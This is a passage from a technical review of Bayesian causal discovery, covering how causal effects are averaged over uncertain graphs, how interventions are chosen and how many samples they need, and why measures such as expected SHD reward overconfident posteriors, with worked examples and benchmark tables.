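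The program computes the exact probabilities of all parent sets in time proportional to $d \cdot 3^d$, using recursions like Tian and He's. With 20 variables and at most six parents per variable, this took about 25 minutes on a laptop. A variant computes the probability that one variable affects another through any directed path, a calculation that previously took time proportional to $d^2 \cdot 5^d$.

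Pensar and colleagues simulated 50 networks of 20 variables, with about four neighbours per variable and 50, 200 or 800 observations. They compared the mean of each method's output with the true effect. BIDA had the smallest squared error, especially in small samples, and clearly beat the versions of IDA that use the PC algorithm, including one that resamples the data. Even the version of IDA that was given the true CPDAG only approached BIDA's accuracy as the sample grew. BIDA's advantage over that version can't come from a better graph, so its regression prior probably helped by shrinking noisy estimates towards zero. The comparison shows that averaging gives good point estimates, but because it uses only the mean of each posterior, it doesn't test whether the separate peaks have the right weights.

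The path probabilities worked better than BIDA for finding which effects exist at all, but BIDA was better at finding effects of at least 0.2 in the larger samples.

They then used 853 of the protein measurements, from cells without targeted perturbations. Of the 13 strongest effects, seven agree with the network that biologists accept. The list includes these pairs, with the posterior mean of the effect's absolute size:

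| Pair | One direction | Other direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AKT and ERK | AKT→ERK 0.54 | ERK→AKT 0.28 |
| PKC and P38 | PKC→P38 0.35 | P38→PKC 0.23 |
| RAF and MEK | RAF→MEK 0.35 | MEK→RAF 0.33 |
| PIP3 and PIP2 | PIP3→PIP2 0.19 | PIP2→PIP3 0.15 |

Twelve of the 13 effects form six pairs, each with the same two variables in opposite directions. An acyclic system can contain only one direction of each pair, so at most seven of the 13 effects could be right. For RAF and MEK, the two numbers are so close that the data provide almost no evidence about direction. Readers can't see this in a ranked list of effects unless they look for the reverse of each entry.

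Kvisgaard and Pensar (2025), in *Bayesian estimation of causal effects from observational categorical data*, extend BIDA to categorical variables, where there is no slope to report. To measure how much the outcome's distribution changes when the cause is set to each of its values, they take the average divergence of these distributions from their mean. If B = 1 has probability 0.2 when A is set to 0 and 0.8 when A is set to 1, the effect is 0.28 bits, out of a maximum of 1. They sample graphs with partition MCMC, so the method can handle more than about 20 variables, and they can set an effect to exactly zero when a sampled graph has no directed path from the cause to the outcome. This corrects the spike in the example above, but a single arrow with the wrong direction can then remove a real effect, even when the graph has the right parents for the cause and BIDA's original estimate would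 still be right.

### Effects that do not depend on the uncertain part of the graph

Some effects are certain even when the graph is uncertain. In the mouse family, the three members of the class differ only in the arrows at the genetic modification. The offspring's parents are the father and the mother in all three, so the effect of the offspring's weight on the grand-offspring's weight is the same.

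Teh, Sadeghi and Soo, in *Towards Robust Causal Effect Identification Beyond Markov Equivalence*, extend this to graphs from different classes. They show that, roughly, the effect is the same in every candidate graph if it is determined within each class and the cause has the same parents in all of them. If we also doubted whether the modification is related to the mother's weight, the effect on the grand-offspring would still be the same. A posterior over graphs can therefore have several bits of entropy from both kinds of uncertainty while the effect of interest is only as uncertain as an ordinary regression slope.

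### Averaging the whole outcome distribution

With nonlinear mechanisms, one number can't describe an effect, and the natural target is the full distribution of the outcome after an intervention. Writing $\mathrm{do}(x)$ for setting X to $x$ from outside, the Bayesian average is

$$p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x), D) = \sum_G p(G \mid D) \int p(y \mid \mathrm{do}(x), G, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid G, D)\, d\theta$$

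Suppose the model X→Y has slope 1 and both noise variances equal to 1, and the equivalent model Y→X is equally probable. If we set X to 2, Y has mean 2 and variance 1 under X→Y, but mean 0 and variance 2 under Y→X. Averaging over the graphs gives an even mixture of these two distributions. The mixture's mean is 1, which is wrong under both graphs, so it is better to show the whole mixture than its mean.

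Computing this average normally requires sampling graphs and then fitting mechanisms for each one. *Estimating Interventional Distributions with Uncertain Causal Graphs through Meta-Learning* replaces both steps with one network, MACE-TNP, which trains on observational and interventional data from simulated systems. Given observations and a proposed intervention, it learns to predict the outcome's distribution without producing a graph. In the two-variable linear Gaussian model with unknown variances, observations can't determine the causal direction. As the sample grew, the network's output correctly approached the exact Bayesian average rather than the true distribution after the intervention.

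On harder problems, the researchers scored each method by how improbable it made the true outcomes, so lower is better. NOGAM+GP commits to a single graph, and the others average over graphs:

| Method | 3 variables, Gaussian processes | 3 variables, neural networks | 20 variables | 40 variables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MACE-TNP | 563.9 | 527.9 | 660.4 | 665.8 |
| DECI | 632.0 | 588.0 | 686.3 | 683.0 |
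| BCI-GPN | 628.5 | 706.8 | too slow | too slow |
| DiBS-GP | 644.2 | 807.6 | 701.9 | 711.5 |
| ARCO-GP | 630.7 | 851.2 | 701.9 | 712.1 |
| NOGAM+GP | 749.4 | 815.6 | 942.7 | 986.0 |

The single-graph method, NOGAM, was worst in three of the four settings, and by a wide margin with 20 or more variables. Part of that gap comes from the different algorithm NOGAM uses to find its graph, not from ignoring other graphs. In the remaining setting, NOGAM beat ARCO-GP and nearly tied with DiBS-GP. Those two methods average over graphs, but that didn't make up for modeling the mechanisms as Gaussian processes when the data came from neural networks.

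MACE-TNP also had the advantage of training on the same kinds of mechanism as the test data. When the researchers trained it only on Gaussian processes and tested it on neural networks, its score worsened from 527.9 to 608.3, slightly behind DECI's. On the protein data, it scored 998.9 and DECI 1000.9, with standard errors above 100.

### Asking which graphs could explain a large effect

A scientist may ask what the system would have to look like if an effect were large. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* conditions the posterior over graphs and slopes on the event that the effect exceeds a threshold. In the example posterior, conditioning on "A affects B" leaves only A→C→B, whose probability rises from 0.1 to 1. This increase comes from an assumption rather than new data, so it is not evidence for the chain. The probability that A affects B is 0.1 with equal weights,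 but could be anything from 0 to 0.3 with other weights.

Large effects may be so improbable that an ordinary sample of graphs contains none. The method therefore raises the effect-size threshold gradually. In each round, it keeps the sampled graphs with the largest effects, copies them to restore the sample size, and varies the copies with MCMC steps that never let an effect fall below the current threshold. Multiplying the fractions kept in each round gives the probability that the effect reaches the final threshold. If half the graphs are kept in each of ten rounds, that probability is about 1 in 1,000.

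With four variables, the estimates were close to the exact values obtained by listing every graph, while DiBS overestimated these probabilities by orders of magnitude. With eight variables, ordinary samplers soon found no graphs beyond the more extreme thresholds. In another eight-variable test, the researchers conditioned on ranges around the true values of several effects, and using more effects reduced the average SHD to the true DAG from 5.3 to 2.3. Knowing some effects can therefore determine edge directions that observational data leave open, if that knowledge is correct.

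On the full set of 7,466 protein measurements, the ordinary posterior put much of its probability on PIP3 having no effect on PIP2, although biologists accept that there is one. After conditioning on an effect of at least 0.77, nearly every sampled graph contained both a direct arrow from PIP3 to PIP2 and a route through the protein Plcg. An experimenter could use these graphs to decide which protein to block first, but the conditioning doesn't make the large effect any more likely.

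### Confidence sets without a prior

A common shortcut is to learn one graph and then compute a confidence interval for the effect as if that graph were known. Strieder and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence in Causal Discovery with Linear Causal Models*, call this overly optimistic, because the interval ignores the possibility that the graph is wrong. They work with linear Gaussian models in which all noise variances are equal, and build confidence sets by inverting tests:

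1. Pick a possible value of the effect, such as 0.4.
2. Test whether the data are compatible with some graph and some parameters that give this value.
3. Keep the value if the test doesn't reject it, and repeat for all other values.

With tests at the 5% level, the confidence set excludes the true value in at most 5% of samples, whichever graph is true. If the data are compatible both with a graph in which X affects Y and with one in which it doesn't, the set contains zero as well as a range of other values. Unlike BIDA's posterior, it doesn't show which of these values are more probable. Strieder and Drton (2023), in *Confidence in Causal Inference under Structure Uncertainty in Linear Causal Models*, develop the approach for total effects in systems with more variables, and return to it in *Dual Likelihood for Causal Inference under Structure Uncertainty* (2024).

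Equal variances make the whole graph identifiable, so these sets account only for uncertainty from limited data. If the variances could differ, every member of the true equivalence class would remain compatible with the data, however large the sample. For the effect of A on B in the Gaussian system above, the set would always contain values near both 0 and 1, much like a robust credible region.

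## Using interventions to remove what observation cannot

An experiment that sets A from outside can show whether A affects B in the last example, which no amount of observational data can do. This section explains what such experiments can show, how many samples they need and how to choose between them.

### How an intervention splits an equivalence class

When an experimenter sets a variable, its usual causes stop affecting it, so the graph for the new data is the old graph without the arrows into that variable. Two graphs remain indistinguishable only if they are Markov equivalent both before and after those arrows are removed. Graphs that meet this condition for every intervention carried out form an interventional equivalence class.

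For the three equivalent graphs over A, C and B, the cuts give:

| Graph | After setting C | After setting A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A→C→B | C→B, with A unconnected | A→C→B |
| A←C→B | A←C→B | C→B, with A unconnected |
| A←C←B | C→A, with B unconnected | B→C, with A unconnected |

Setting C separates all three graphs, because only B responds in A→C→B, both A and B respond in A←C→B, and only A responds in A←C←B. Setting A separates only A→C→B from the other two. In those two, it removes the edge into A and leaves only the edge between B and C, whose direction the new data can't show.

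With enough data, setting one variable reveals the direction of every edge at that variable, and other directions may follow. In the earlier line of 40 variables, suppose we set X₂₀. If X₂₁ is the only neighbour that responds, the root is to the left of X₂₀ and every edge to the right of X₂₀ points right. That leaves 19 of the 40 graphs. If we keep setting the middle variable among the remaining candidates, we need at most five interventions to find the root.

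Bayes' rule needs only a small change to use such data. Zemplenyi and Miller leave a case out of a variable's own factor if the experimenter set that variable, but keep the case in all the other factors. If some cases come from setting X, the scores of X→Y and Y→X both use all cases for Y's factor and only the observational ones for X's. But Y has X as its parent in the first graph and no parents in the second, so the cancellation behind score equivalence no longer works and the two scores can differ.

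Hauser and Bühlmann (2013) point out in *Jointly interventional and observational data* that even a single case per intervention is useful, because all the data sets share one graph and one set of mechanism parameters. They also prove that the BIC, a standard large-sample score, finds the right interventional class in linear Gaussian models.

Many real interventions are soft. RNA interference often changes a gene's activity only modestly, and gene deletions may fail in some cells. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (Yang, Katcoff and Uhler, 2018) proves that soft interventions identify the same classes as perfect ones if observational data are also available. If X causes Y, a soft intervention on X changes the distribution of X but not the distribution of Y given X. If Y causes X, it changes the distribution of X given Y but not the distribution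 of Y.

This comparison needs observational data as a baseline. Suppose we have only two data sets, one with a soft intervention on X and the other with a soft intervention on Y. Both mechanisms then differ between the data sets, so an arrow in either direction can explain the data. Perfect interventions would still identify the direction, because X and Y become independent only when the experimenter sets the effect.

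The number of interventions needed to identify a whole graph depends on its density. In *Size of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes in Random DAG Models*, Katz, Shanmugam and colleagues (2019) generated random graphs by joining each pair of variables with a fixed probability and directing the edges along a random ordering. They repeatedly intervened on the variable that would determine the most edge directions, assuming unlimited data each time. When the probability of an edge was 0.5, one intervention identified about half the graphs completely, and two identified nearly all of them, even with 110 variables. When it was 0.1, one or two interventions hardly raised the share of fully identified graphs. Katz and colleagues attribute this to sparse graphs having separate components, since an intervention in one component doesn't determine edge directions in another.

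### How many samples of each kind

Suppose X causes Y with slope $w$, and the experimenter sets X to $x$ in some of $N$ cases. Let $\eta$ be the share of cases that are observational. As before, $v_X$ is the variance of X, $v_\varepsilon$ is the noise variance and $V = w^2v_X + v_\varepsilon$ is the variance of Y. Let $Q = w^2x^2 + v_\varepsilon$ be the average of $Y^2$ when X is set to $x$. *The relative value of interventional and observational samples* proves that the posterior probability of the wrong graphs falls roughly as $e^{-N D_{12}(\eta)}$, where

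$$D_{12}(\eta) = \tfrac12 \log \frac{\eta V + (1-\eta)\,Q}{V^{\eta}\; v_\varepsilon^{\,1-\eta}}$$

The formula measures how much worse Y→X describes the values of Y than the true graph does. Under Y→X, setting X doesn't affect Y, so one distribution with mean zero has to fit all the values. Its best variance is the weighted average in the numerator. Under the true graph, Y has variance $V$ in the observational cases and the smaller variance $v_\varepsilon$, around the predicted value $wx$, in the interventional cases.

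If $w$ and both variances are 1 and the experimenter sets X to 2, then $V = 2$ and $Q = 5$. With ten cases of each kind,

$$D_{12}(0.5) = \tfrac12\log\frac{3.5}{\sqrt 2} \approx 0.453, \qquad e^{-20 \times 0.453} \approx 10^{-4}$$

Other mixtures give:

| Observational cases | Interventional cases | Approximate probability of the wrong graphs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
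| 0 | 20 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0 | 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 90 | 10 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

These figures include only the leading exponential term. They leave out slower-changing factors and the prior, both of which can matter with 20 cases.

The first three rows have the same total number of cases, and each observation that replaces an intervention makes the result worse. But observations are usually easier to collect, so it may be fairer to compare rows with the same number of interventions. Adding 90 observations to ten interventional cases reduces the error about tenfold, while adding ten more interventional cases reduces it about three thousandfold.

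Replacing some interventions with observations can help when the intervention is weak. If the experimenter sets X to 0.2, Y's mean hardly changes, and the main evidence is that Y's variance drops from 2 to 1. To detect the drop, we need to know the variance without the intervention, which observational cases help us estimate. Evidence accumulates at a rate of about 0.020 per case with interventions alone, and 0.038 when 36% of the cases are observational.

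Now suppose X causes Y and the experimenter sets Y. X doesn't respond, which rules out Y→X. But X also wouldn't respond if the variables were unconnected, so interventional data alone can't distinguish X→Y from the graph without an arrow. Observational data can, because they show the correlation, but they can't distinguish X→Y from Y→X. The rate is therefore zero with only one kind of data and highest with some mix of the two.

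In the same example, with ten observations and ten interventions that set Y to 2, the probability of the wrong graphs is about 0.07, compared with 10⁻⁴ when the experimenter sets the cause instead. The best split of the 20 cases, about 13 observations and 7 interventions on Y, lowers the 0.07 only to 0.06. The experimenter doesn't know in advance which variable is the cause, so keeping some observational data is a sensible precaution.

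If the variables are unconnected, the probability of a false arrow falls only as $1/\sqrt N$ for any fixed mixture of observations and interventions, as it does with observations alone.

### Choosing the most informative intervention

Bayesian experimental design chooses the experiment with the largest expected information gain, here the expected fall in the entropy of the graph posterior. Calculating this directly means simulating many possible data sets for each intervention and computing a new posterior for each one, which takes far too long.

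Zemplenyi and Miller avoid the simulations by asking what an experiment would teach with unlimited replicates. It would then show which group of indistinguishable graphs contains the true one, and nothing more. By their limit theorem from an earlier section, the expected fall in entropy is the entropy of these groups under the current posterior. The method has four steps:

1. Sample graphs from the current posterior.
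2. For each variable one could set, delete the arrows into it from every sampled graph.
3. Group the graphs whose cut versions are Markov equivalent, and compute the entropy of the groups.
4. Set the variable with the highest entropy, add the new data and repeat.

If the three equivalent graphs over A, C and B each have probability 1/3, setting C distinguishes all three and removes all $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of uncertainty. Setting A only separates one graph, with probability 1/3, from the other two, with total probability 2/3. This removes 0.92 bits and leaves 0.67 on average.

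The ranking changes if the equivalence class is also uncertain. The earlier example posterior gave 0.6 to the collider A→C←B and 0.1 to each of the three equivalent graphs and the empty graph:

| Next data | Groups | Expected fall (bits) | Expected remainder (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More observations | collider 0.6; three equivalent graphs 0.3; no arrows 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.48 |
| Set C | collider or no arrows 0.7; the other three 0.1 each | 1.36 | 0.41 |
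| Set A | collider 0.6; A→C→B 0.1; A←C→B or A←C←B 0.2; no arrows 0.1 | 1.57 | 0.20 |

Setting C cuts both arrows of the collider, making it look like the empty graph. Setting A cuts neither arrow, so that experiment also provides evidence about the equivalence class. An analyst who can easily collect many observations could identify the class first, and should then set C if it is the class of three.

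The criterion does not account for the strength of an intervention. Setting X to 0.2 and setting it to 2 divide the graphs into the same groups, but with interventional data alone, evidence accumulates about forty times faster at 2. *Bayesian Intervention Optimization for Causal Discovery* (2024) instead maximises the probability that an experiment will give decisive and correct evidence.

An analyst may also care about only one effect. *Active Bayesian Causal Inference* gives a method for choosing the intervention that is most informative about a stated causal question. If the class of three is certain and the question is whether A affects B, setting A answers it. Setting C as well could reveal more about the graph, but nothing more about this question.

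Sometimes no available experiment helps. If A is the only variable we can set, we cannot distinguish A←C→B from A←C←B. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) notes that, with noiseless answers and finitely many candidates, the expected gain is zero exactly when an experiment separates none of them. Zero expected gain is therefore a reason to stop experimenting, even if the entropy is still high.

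### Tests on simulated networks

Zemplenyi and Miller tested their criterion on a network of ten binary variables. They started with 1,000 observations, then made six interventions with 1,000 cases each, and repeated this 50 times. After each step they kept the arrows with a posterior probability of at least 0.5 and counted the errors. With their criterion, they needed far fewer interventions than with random choice to reach the same accuracy. Grouping the graphs by the children, parents or descendants of the variable being set worked about as well as grouping them by equivalence class.

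On an eight-variable network about lung disease, with 300 cases per step, the methods did about equally well after one intervention. Random choice then fell behind, but caught up once every variable had been set, because both methods then had the same kinds of data. A good design therefore helps mainly when the budget doesn't cover every possible experiment. The method's sampler limits it to fewer than 25 variables.

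### Methods for few interventional samples

*Sample Efficient Bayesian Learning of Causal Graphs from Interventions* (Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu, 2024) assumes that the observational distribution is already known, so only identification uncertainty remains. The method assumes no particular form for the mechanisms. When the experimenter sets a variable, the resulting distribution depends only on which way the edges at that variable point. The method therefore keeps a posterior over these local directions instead of whole graphs. A variable with four neighbours has at most 16 combinations of edge directions, even if the equivalence class contains thousands of DAGs.

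The prior probability of each combination is the share of DAGs in the class that contain it, computed with the counting method of Wienöbst and colleagues. The algorithm updates these probabilities on the interventional data, then assembles a graph from the most probable combinations that are consistent with each other.

Zhou and colleagues also calculate how many samples are enough. If no variable has more than $g$ neighbours and the experimenter sets one variable, it is enough to take

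$$m = \frac{2\beta^2}{\Delta^2}\ln\frac{4^{g}}{\delta} + \frac{2}{\Delta}\ln\frac{2^{g}(1-\gamma)(1-p^*)}{p^*\gamma}$$

cases. The true combination, whose prior probability is $p^*$, then gets posterior probability of at least $1-\gamma$ in at least a share $1-\delta$ of experiments. $\Delta$ is the smallest divergence between the distributions that two combinations predict, and $\beta$ limits how strongly a single case can favour one combination over another.

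With three neighbours, $p^* = 1/8$, $\beta = 2$, $\Delta = 0.5$ and both error levels at 0.05, the formula gives about 257 cases. If $\Delta$ is 0.25, it gives about 972. Directions that predict similar outcomes therefore take many cases to determine, even though they are identifiable.

In simulations with 50 random graphs per setting, Zhou and colleagues' method reached a low SHD with far fewer interventional samples than three competitors. Two of the competitors choose interventions adaptively but assume unlimited data from each. Zhou and colleagues choose interventions at random from a list that covers every edge, so their advantage must come from how they use the data rather than how they choose experiments. Tracking all the combinations becomes infeasible in large, dense graphs.

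*Adaptive Online Experimental Design for Causal Discovery* (Elahi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that also chooses interventions adaptively. It shifts samples towards the more informative interventions and stops at a chosen level of confidence in one graph.

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, train a program to choose experiments. They train it on comparisons between candidate interventions because absolute information gains shrink as knowledge accumulates, which makes training on them unstable. On a 30-variable benchmark, its loss was 1.95 ± 0.77, compared with 5.80 ± 0.05 for random interventions. This loss doesn't count wrong arrows, so it isn't comparable to the SHD results. The program learned to concentrate on the parents of colliders. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* describes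 COPEx, which plans several experiments ahead and can account for a budget and varying costs.

### When the posterior behind the choice is wrong

The expected gain is an average over the analyst's current posterior, so an overconfident posterior makes useful experiments look less informative than they are. In an earlier example, changing the unit of Y moved the probability of X→Y to 0.97, although the data contained no evidence about direction. An analyst with that posterior would expect an intervention on X to remove only 0.19 bits of uncertainty about direction, compared with 1 bit under a score-equivalent prior.

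Running the experiment would soon correct the mistake, but the mistake may lead the analyst to spend the budget elsewhere. Odds of 0.97 to 0.03 are a factor of about 32, which about eight extra cases would overcome at the rate of 0.453 in the ten-and-ten example.

Approximate posteriors can cause the same problem. If all thirty DiBS particles contain X→Y, every intervention puts them in a single group with regard to that edge, and the calculated gain from testing its direction is zero. The true posterior may still give each direction a probability of ½. (A later section covers how approximations respond to new interventional data.)

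Zemplenyi and Miller compared two methods for learning a chain of eight variables. Both used the same criterion for choosing interventions, but one had a uniform prior over graphs and the other had a prior based on orderings, which gives chains too little probability. The method with the ordering prior did worse than random choice until the third intervention. Its prior affected both the choice of experiments and the graph inferred from the results, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. On a tree-shaped network, which suits the ordering prior better, the same method had overtaken the one with the uniform prior by the third intervention.

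Wrong assumptions about the system can do more harm. On the protein data, with 1,800 observations and 3,600 cases from interventions on five proteins, no method did particularly well. The inferred graph at first moved further from the accepted network as interventional data was added. This happened even with the best of the 120 possible orders of the five interventions, so a better choice of experiments would not have prevented it.

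When Zemplenyi and Miller simulated data from the accepted network instead, their method came within one arrow of that network, on average, after three interventions. They suggest several reasons why it did worse on the real data. The real system probably contains feedback, and some of the interventions changed a protein's activity rather than its amount, so they may not have just cut the incoming arrows. The real experiment could also target only five of the 11 proteins, a limitation that better modelling could not remove.

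*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that designs optimised for a wrong model can be ineffective or counterproductive. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) concludes that when the model is wrong, a design must be robust to the model's errors as well as informative.

High entropy is also an unreliable guide to where the model is wrong. In one set of simulations in *How Does Bayesian Causal Discovery Fail?*, an unmeasured common cause led to an average posterior probability of 0.83 for a false arrow, while the total entropy hardly changed. A rule that chooses interventions by the largest expected fall in entropy would be unlikely to test that arrow, so a biologist who suspects a common cause should test it even if the rule doesn't select it.

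## Testing whether an approximate posterior is right

An overconfident posterior can lead an analyst to skip the experiment that would correct it. Researchers usually test methods on simulated data, where they know the true graph. But unless the data single out the true graph, a correct posterior also gives probability to other graphs. Most of the usual measures don't account for this and score a posterior by how close it is to the true graph.

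### The usual measures

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues examine eight measures:

| Measure | What it computes |
| --- | --- |
| Expected SHD | Average number of edge changes between a sampled graph and the true one |
| Expected CPDAG SHD | The same, after converting both graphs to CPDAGs |
| AUROC and AUPRC | How well the arrow probabilities rank true arrows above false ones |
| Held-out likelihood | How probable the sampled models make new observations |
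| Interventional likelihood | How probable they make data from interventions the method hasn't seen |
| I-KL and I-MMD | Two distances between the predicted and true distributions after such interventions |

Held-out likelihood can't test how a method divides probability within an equivalence class, because equivalent graphs with matching parameters predict the same observations. It also tends to favour graphs with more arrows.

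### Why expected SHD rewards overconfidence

Suppose a method reports the posterior $q$ while the correct posterior is $p$. We don't know the true graph, but $p$ gives the probability of each candidate, so the expected SHD we should anticipate is

$$S(q) = \sum_G q(G)\,L(G), \qquad L(G) = \sum_{G'} p(G')\,\mathrm{SHD}(G, G')$$

This is an average of the values $L(G)$ weighted by $q(G)$, so it can't be lower than the smallest $L(G)$. A method therefore gets the best score by putting all its probability on the graph with the smallest $L$, however uncertain $p$ is. *Generative Flow Networks* similarly notes that a method with all its probability on the true graph gets a perfect expected SHD but may be a terrible approximation to the posterior.

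The logarithmic score instead charges a method $-\log_2 q(G^*)$ bits, where $G^*$ is the true graph. Its expected value is

$$-\sum_G p(G)\log_2 q(G) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The divergence is zero only if $q = p$, so a method does best by reporting the correct posterior. Here are both scores when A→C→B, A←C→B and A←C←B each have probability 1/3:

| Reported posterior | Expected SHD | Expected log score (bits) |
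| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 on each graph (correct) | 0.89 | 1.58 |
| All on the fork A←C→B | 0.67 | infinite |
| 0.9 on the fork, 0.05 on each chain | 0.70 | 2.93 |
| Each edge's direction drawn independently | 0.89 | 1.84 |

Lower is better for both. The approximation in the last row, from an earlier section, gives the excluded collider a probability of 1/9. Its expected SHD equals that of the correct posterior, because SHD adds up errors one pair of variables at a time and both posteriors have the same probabilities for each pair. AUROC also uses only these probabilities, so neither measure can detect the missing correlation between edges that Dhir and colleagues criticise in earlier methods.

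The log score also separates the two kinds of uncertainty. If $M^*$ is the true equivalence class, then

$$-\log_2 q(G^*) = -\log_2 q(M^*) - \log_2 q(G^* \mid M^*)$$

The first term tests the probability the method gives the class, and the second tests how the method divides that probability among the graphs in the class. For the independent directions, the two terms average 0.17 and 1.67 bits, compared with 0 and 1.58 for the correct posterior. But a method that returns only thirty graphs gives every other graph probability zero, so its score is often infinite.

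The Brier score, the mean squared error of the arrow probabilities, is a finite alternative. Averaged over the four possible arrows at C, its expected value is 0.22 for the correct posterior and 0.33 for the fork alone, so it penalises overconfidence. But because it uses only arrow probabilities, it gives the posterior with independent directions the same 0.22 as the correct one. Few data sets justify a posterior with probability one for every true arrow and zero for every other arrow, which Zinage describes as "perfectly calibrated".

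*Since Faithfulness Fails*, a 2025 benchmark, uses expected CPDAG SHD because ordinary SHD penalises graphs that are in the right class. This also avoids rewarding a lucky guess about direction. However, the first three rows of the table all have an expected CPDAG SHD of zero, so the measure cannot detect a method that has collapsed onto one member of the class. It is also still linear in $q$, so it rewards putting all the probability on one class.

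The likelihood measures can have the same problem. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues define them as the average log-likelihood of the sampled models, which is also linear. In an earlier example, setting X to 2 gave Y mean 2 and variance 1 under X→Y, but mean 0 and variance 2 under the equally probable Y→X. The expected negative log-likelihood of a new value of Y is 2.67 for a method that reports only X→Y, 2.14 for one that reports only Y→X, and 2.40 for the correct even split, so reporting only Y→X scores better than the correct answer. If we average the two predicted densities before taking the logarithm, the even split scores below 1.88, which is better than reporting either graph alone.

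### Measures compared with the exact posterior

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tested the measures on linear Gaussian systems with five variables, where they could compute the posterior by enumerating every DAG. The graph was identifiable in the simulations with equal noise variances but not in those with unequal variances. Each data set had 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 observations.

The five methods were BCD Nets, DiBS, VBG, a bootstrap and a version of DiBS with a single particle. Some comparisons also included DiBS with the BGe score. The researchers ran each method from three random starts on each of 20 data sets, giving 60 runs per method. They measured the distance from the exact posterior with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

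$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(G,G') + \mathbb{E}\,k(H,H') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(G,H)$$

Here $G$ and $G'$ are independent draws from the approximation, $H$ and $H'$ are independent draws from the exact posterior, and $k$ measures how similar two graphs are. If the two distributions are the same, the MMD is zero. A second MMD compared the mechanism parameters.

With five observations, the exact posterior scored worse on the usual measures than some of its approximations. The researchers then ranked the methods by each measure. With five observations, the rankings by graph measures had little or no correlation with the ranking by graph MMD, and in the non-identifiable case, expected SHD and AUPRC also disagreed with each other. With 100 observations, the graph measures agreed much better with the MMD, especially in the identifiable case. The pattern was similar after the researchers rescaled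 all variables to the same variance.

Each ranking included only a handful of methods, so the individual correlations are rough. Still, the result casts doubt on many published comparisons. DiBS and BCD Nets were tested with 100 observations on up to 50 and 64 variables, respectively. At those largest sizes, the ratio of about two observations per variable is much closer to that of five observations on five variables than to that of 100 observations on five variables.

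More data don't fully solve the problem when the graph is non-identifiable. In an example from the paper's appendix, the correct posterior has an expected SHD of 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.66, even with a large sample. A wrong posterior that happens to favour the true graph does better on both metrics, with an expected SHD of 0.25 and an AUROC of 1.

Several measures are linear, which partly explains why the exact posterior did badly, but its prior may also have contributed. A correct posterior is guaranteed the best expected log score only if its prior matches the simulator. In the identifiable simulations, the noise variance was 1, but the prior given for the exact calculation assigns only about a 0.2% chance to a variance that large. In the non-identifiable case, the researchers used BGe and note that its prior doesn't match how they generated the parameters. With five observations, such mismatches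 could greatly affect the posterior.

None of the methods approximated the exact posterior well. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023), which introduced JSP-GFN, gives figures for individual arrows. It compares each method's arrow probabilities with exact values on 20 data sets, each with five variables and 100 observations:

| Method | Root-mean-square error | Correlation with exact values |
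| --- | --- | --- |
| Structure MCMC with parameters | 0.357 | 0.07 |
| Bootstrap with PC | 0.305 | 0.57 |
| Bootstrap with GES | 0.263 | 0.64 |
| DiBS | 0.312 | 0.74 |
| VBG | 0.237 | 0.82 |
| BCD Nets | 0.215 | 0.82 |
| JSP-GFN | 0.018 | 1.00 |

DiBS has a higher correlation and a larger error than either bootstrap, so it ranks the arrows better but estimates their probabilities less accurately. JSP-GFN performs far better than the others, but its developers ran the test, which covers only small systems.

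*Bayesian learning of Causal Structure and Mechanisms with GFlowNets and Variational Bayes* (2022), the VBG paper, also compares the probabilities of directed paths and Markov blankets. A variable's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Equivalent graphs have the same Markov blankets, so errors in Markov blanket probabilities mean that the probabilities of the equivalence classes are wrong. Errors in arrow and path probabilities can come from misrepresenting either the uncertainty from limited data or the uncertainty from non-identifiability.

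### Too little entropy

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues also estimated the entropy of each approximation. Most methods produced approximations with about the same entropy as the exact posterior, but those from DiBS always had very little. They used DiBS+, whose weights can exaggerate the probability of the leading graph, and gave it an informative prior. For one type of random graph, this prior dominated when data were scarce, and DiBS returned a graph without arrows.

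The entropy estimate measures how much the sampled models differ in the likelihood they assign to held-out observations, not the entropy of the graphs themselves. Two equivalent graphs with matching parameters assign the same likelihood, so the estimate can miss uncertainty between them. A method could match the exact posterior's estimated entropy and still put all its probability on one member of each equivalence class.

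In another test, the researchers started with ten observations of a ten-variable system and repeatedly added five interventional cases, retraining the methods each time. The posterior's entropy should generally fall as interventions determine the directions of edges. The paper's text reports a clear fall for VBG and BCD Nets but not necessarily for DiBS or the bootstrap, while a figure caption reports no substantial fall for any method. By either account, some methods did not reliably become more certain, even though the added data should have reduced both kinds of uncertainty.

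### Testing a posterior by using it

Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues suggest judging methods by how well they estimate causal effects or choose experiments. Emezue, Drouin and colleagues (2023) had already tested methods on estimating causal effects in *Benchmarking Bayesian Causal Discovery Methods for Downstream Treatment Effect Estimation*. They simulated linear Gaussian systems with 20 variables and drew 1,000 graphs from each of seven methods. For each of the 380 ordered pairs of variables, they computed the effect implied by every sampled graph and by every member of the true equivalence class.

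The Wasserstein distance between the two sets of effects is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If A's effect on B is 1 in one of the class's three graphs and 0 in the other two, and a method reports only 0, the distance is 1/3. Precision is the share of reported effect values that occur in the true class, and recall is the share of the class's values that the method reports.

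| Method | Distance, 20 observations | Distance, 100 observations | Precision, 100 observations | Recall, 100 observations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BCD Nets | 0.257 | 0.100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Bootstrap with PC | 0.256 | 0.178 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Bootstrap with GES | 0.328 | 0.165 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Structure MCMC | 0.297 | 0.177 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
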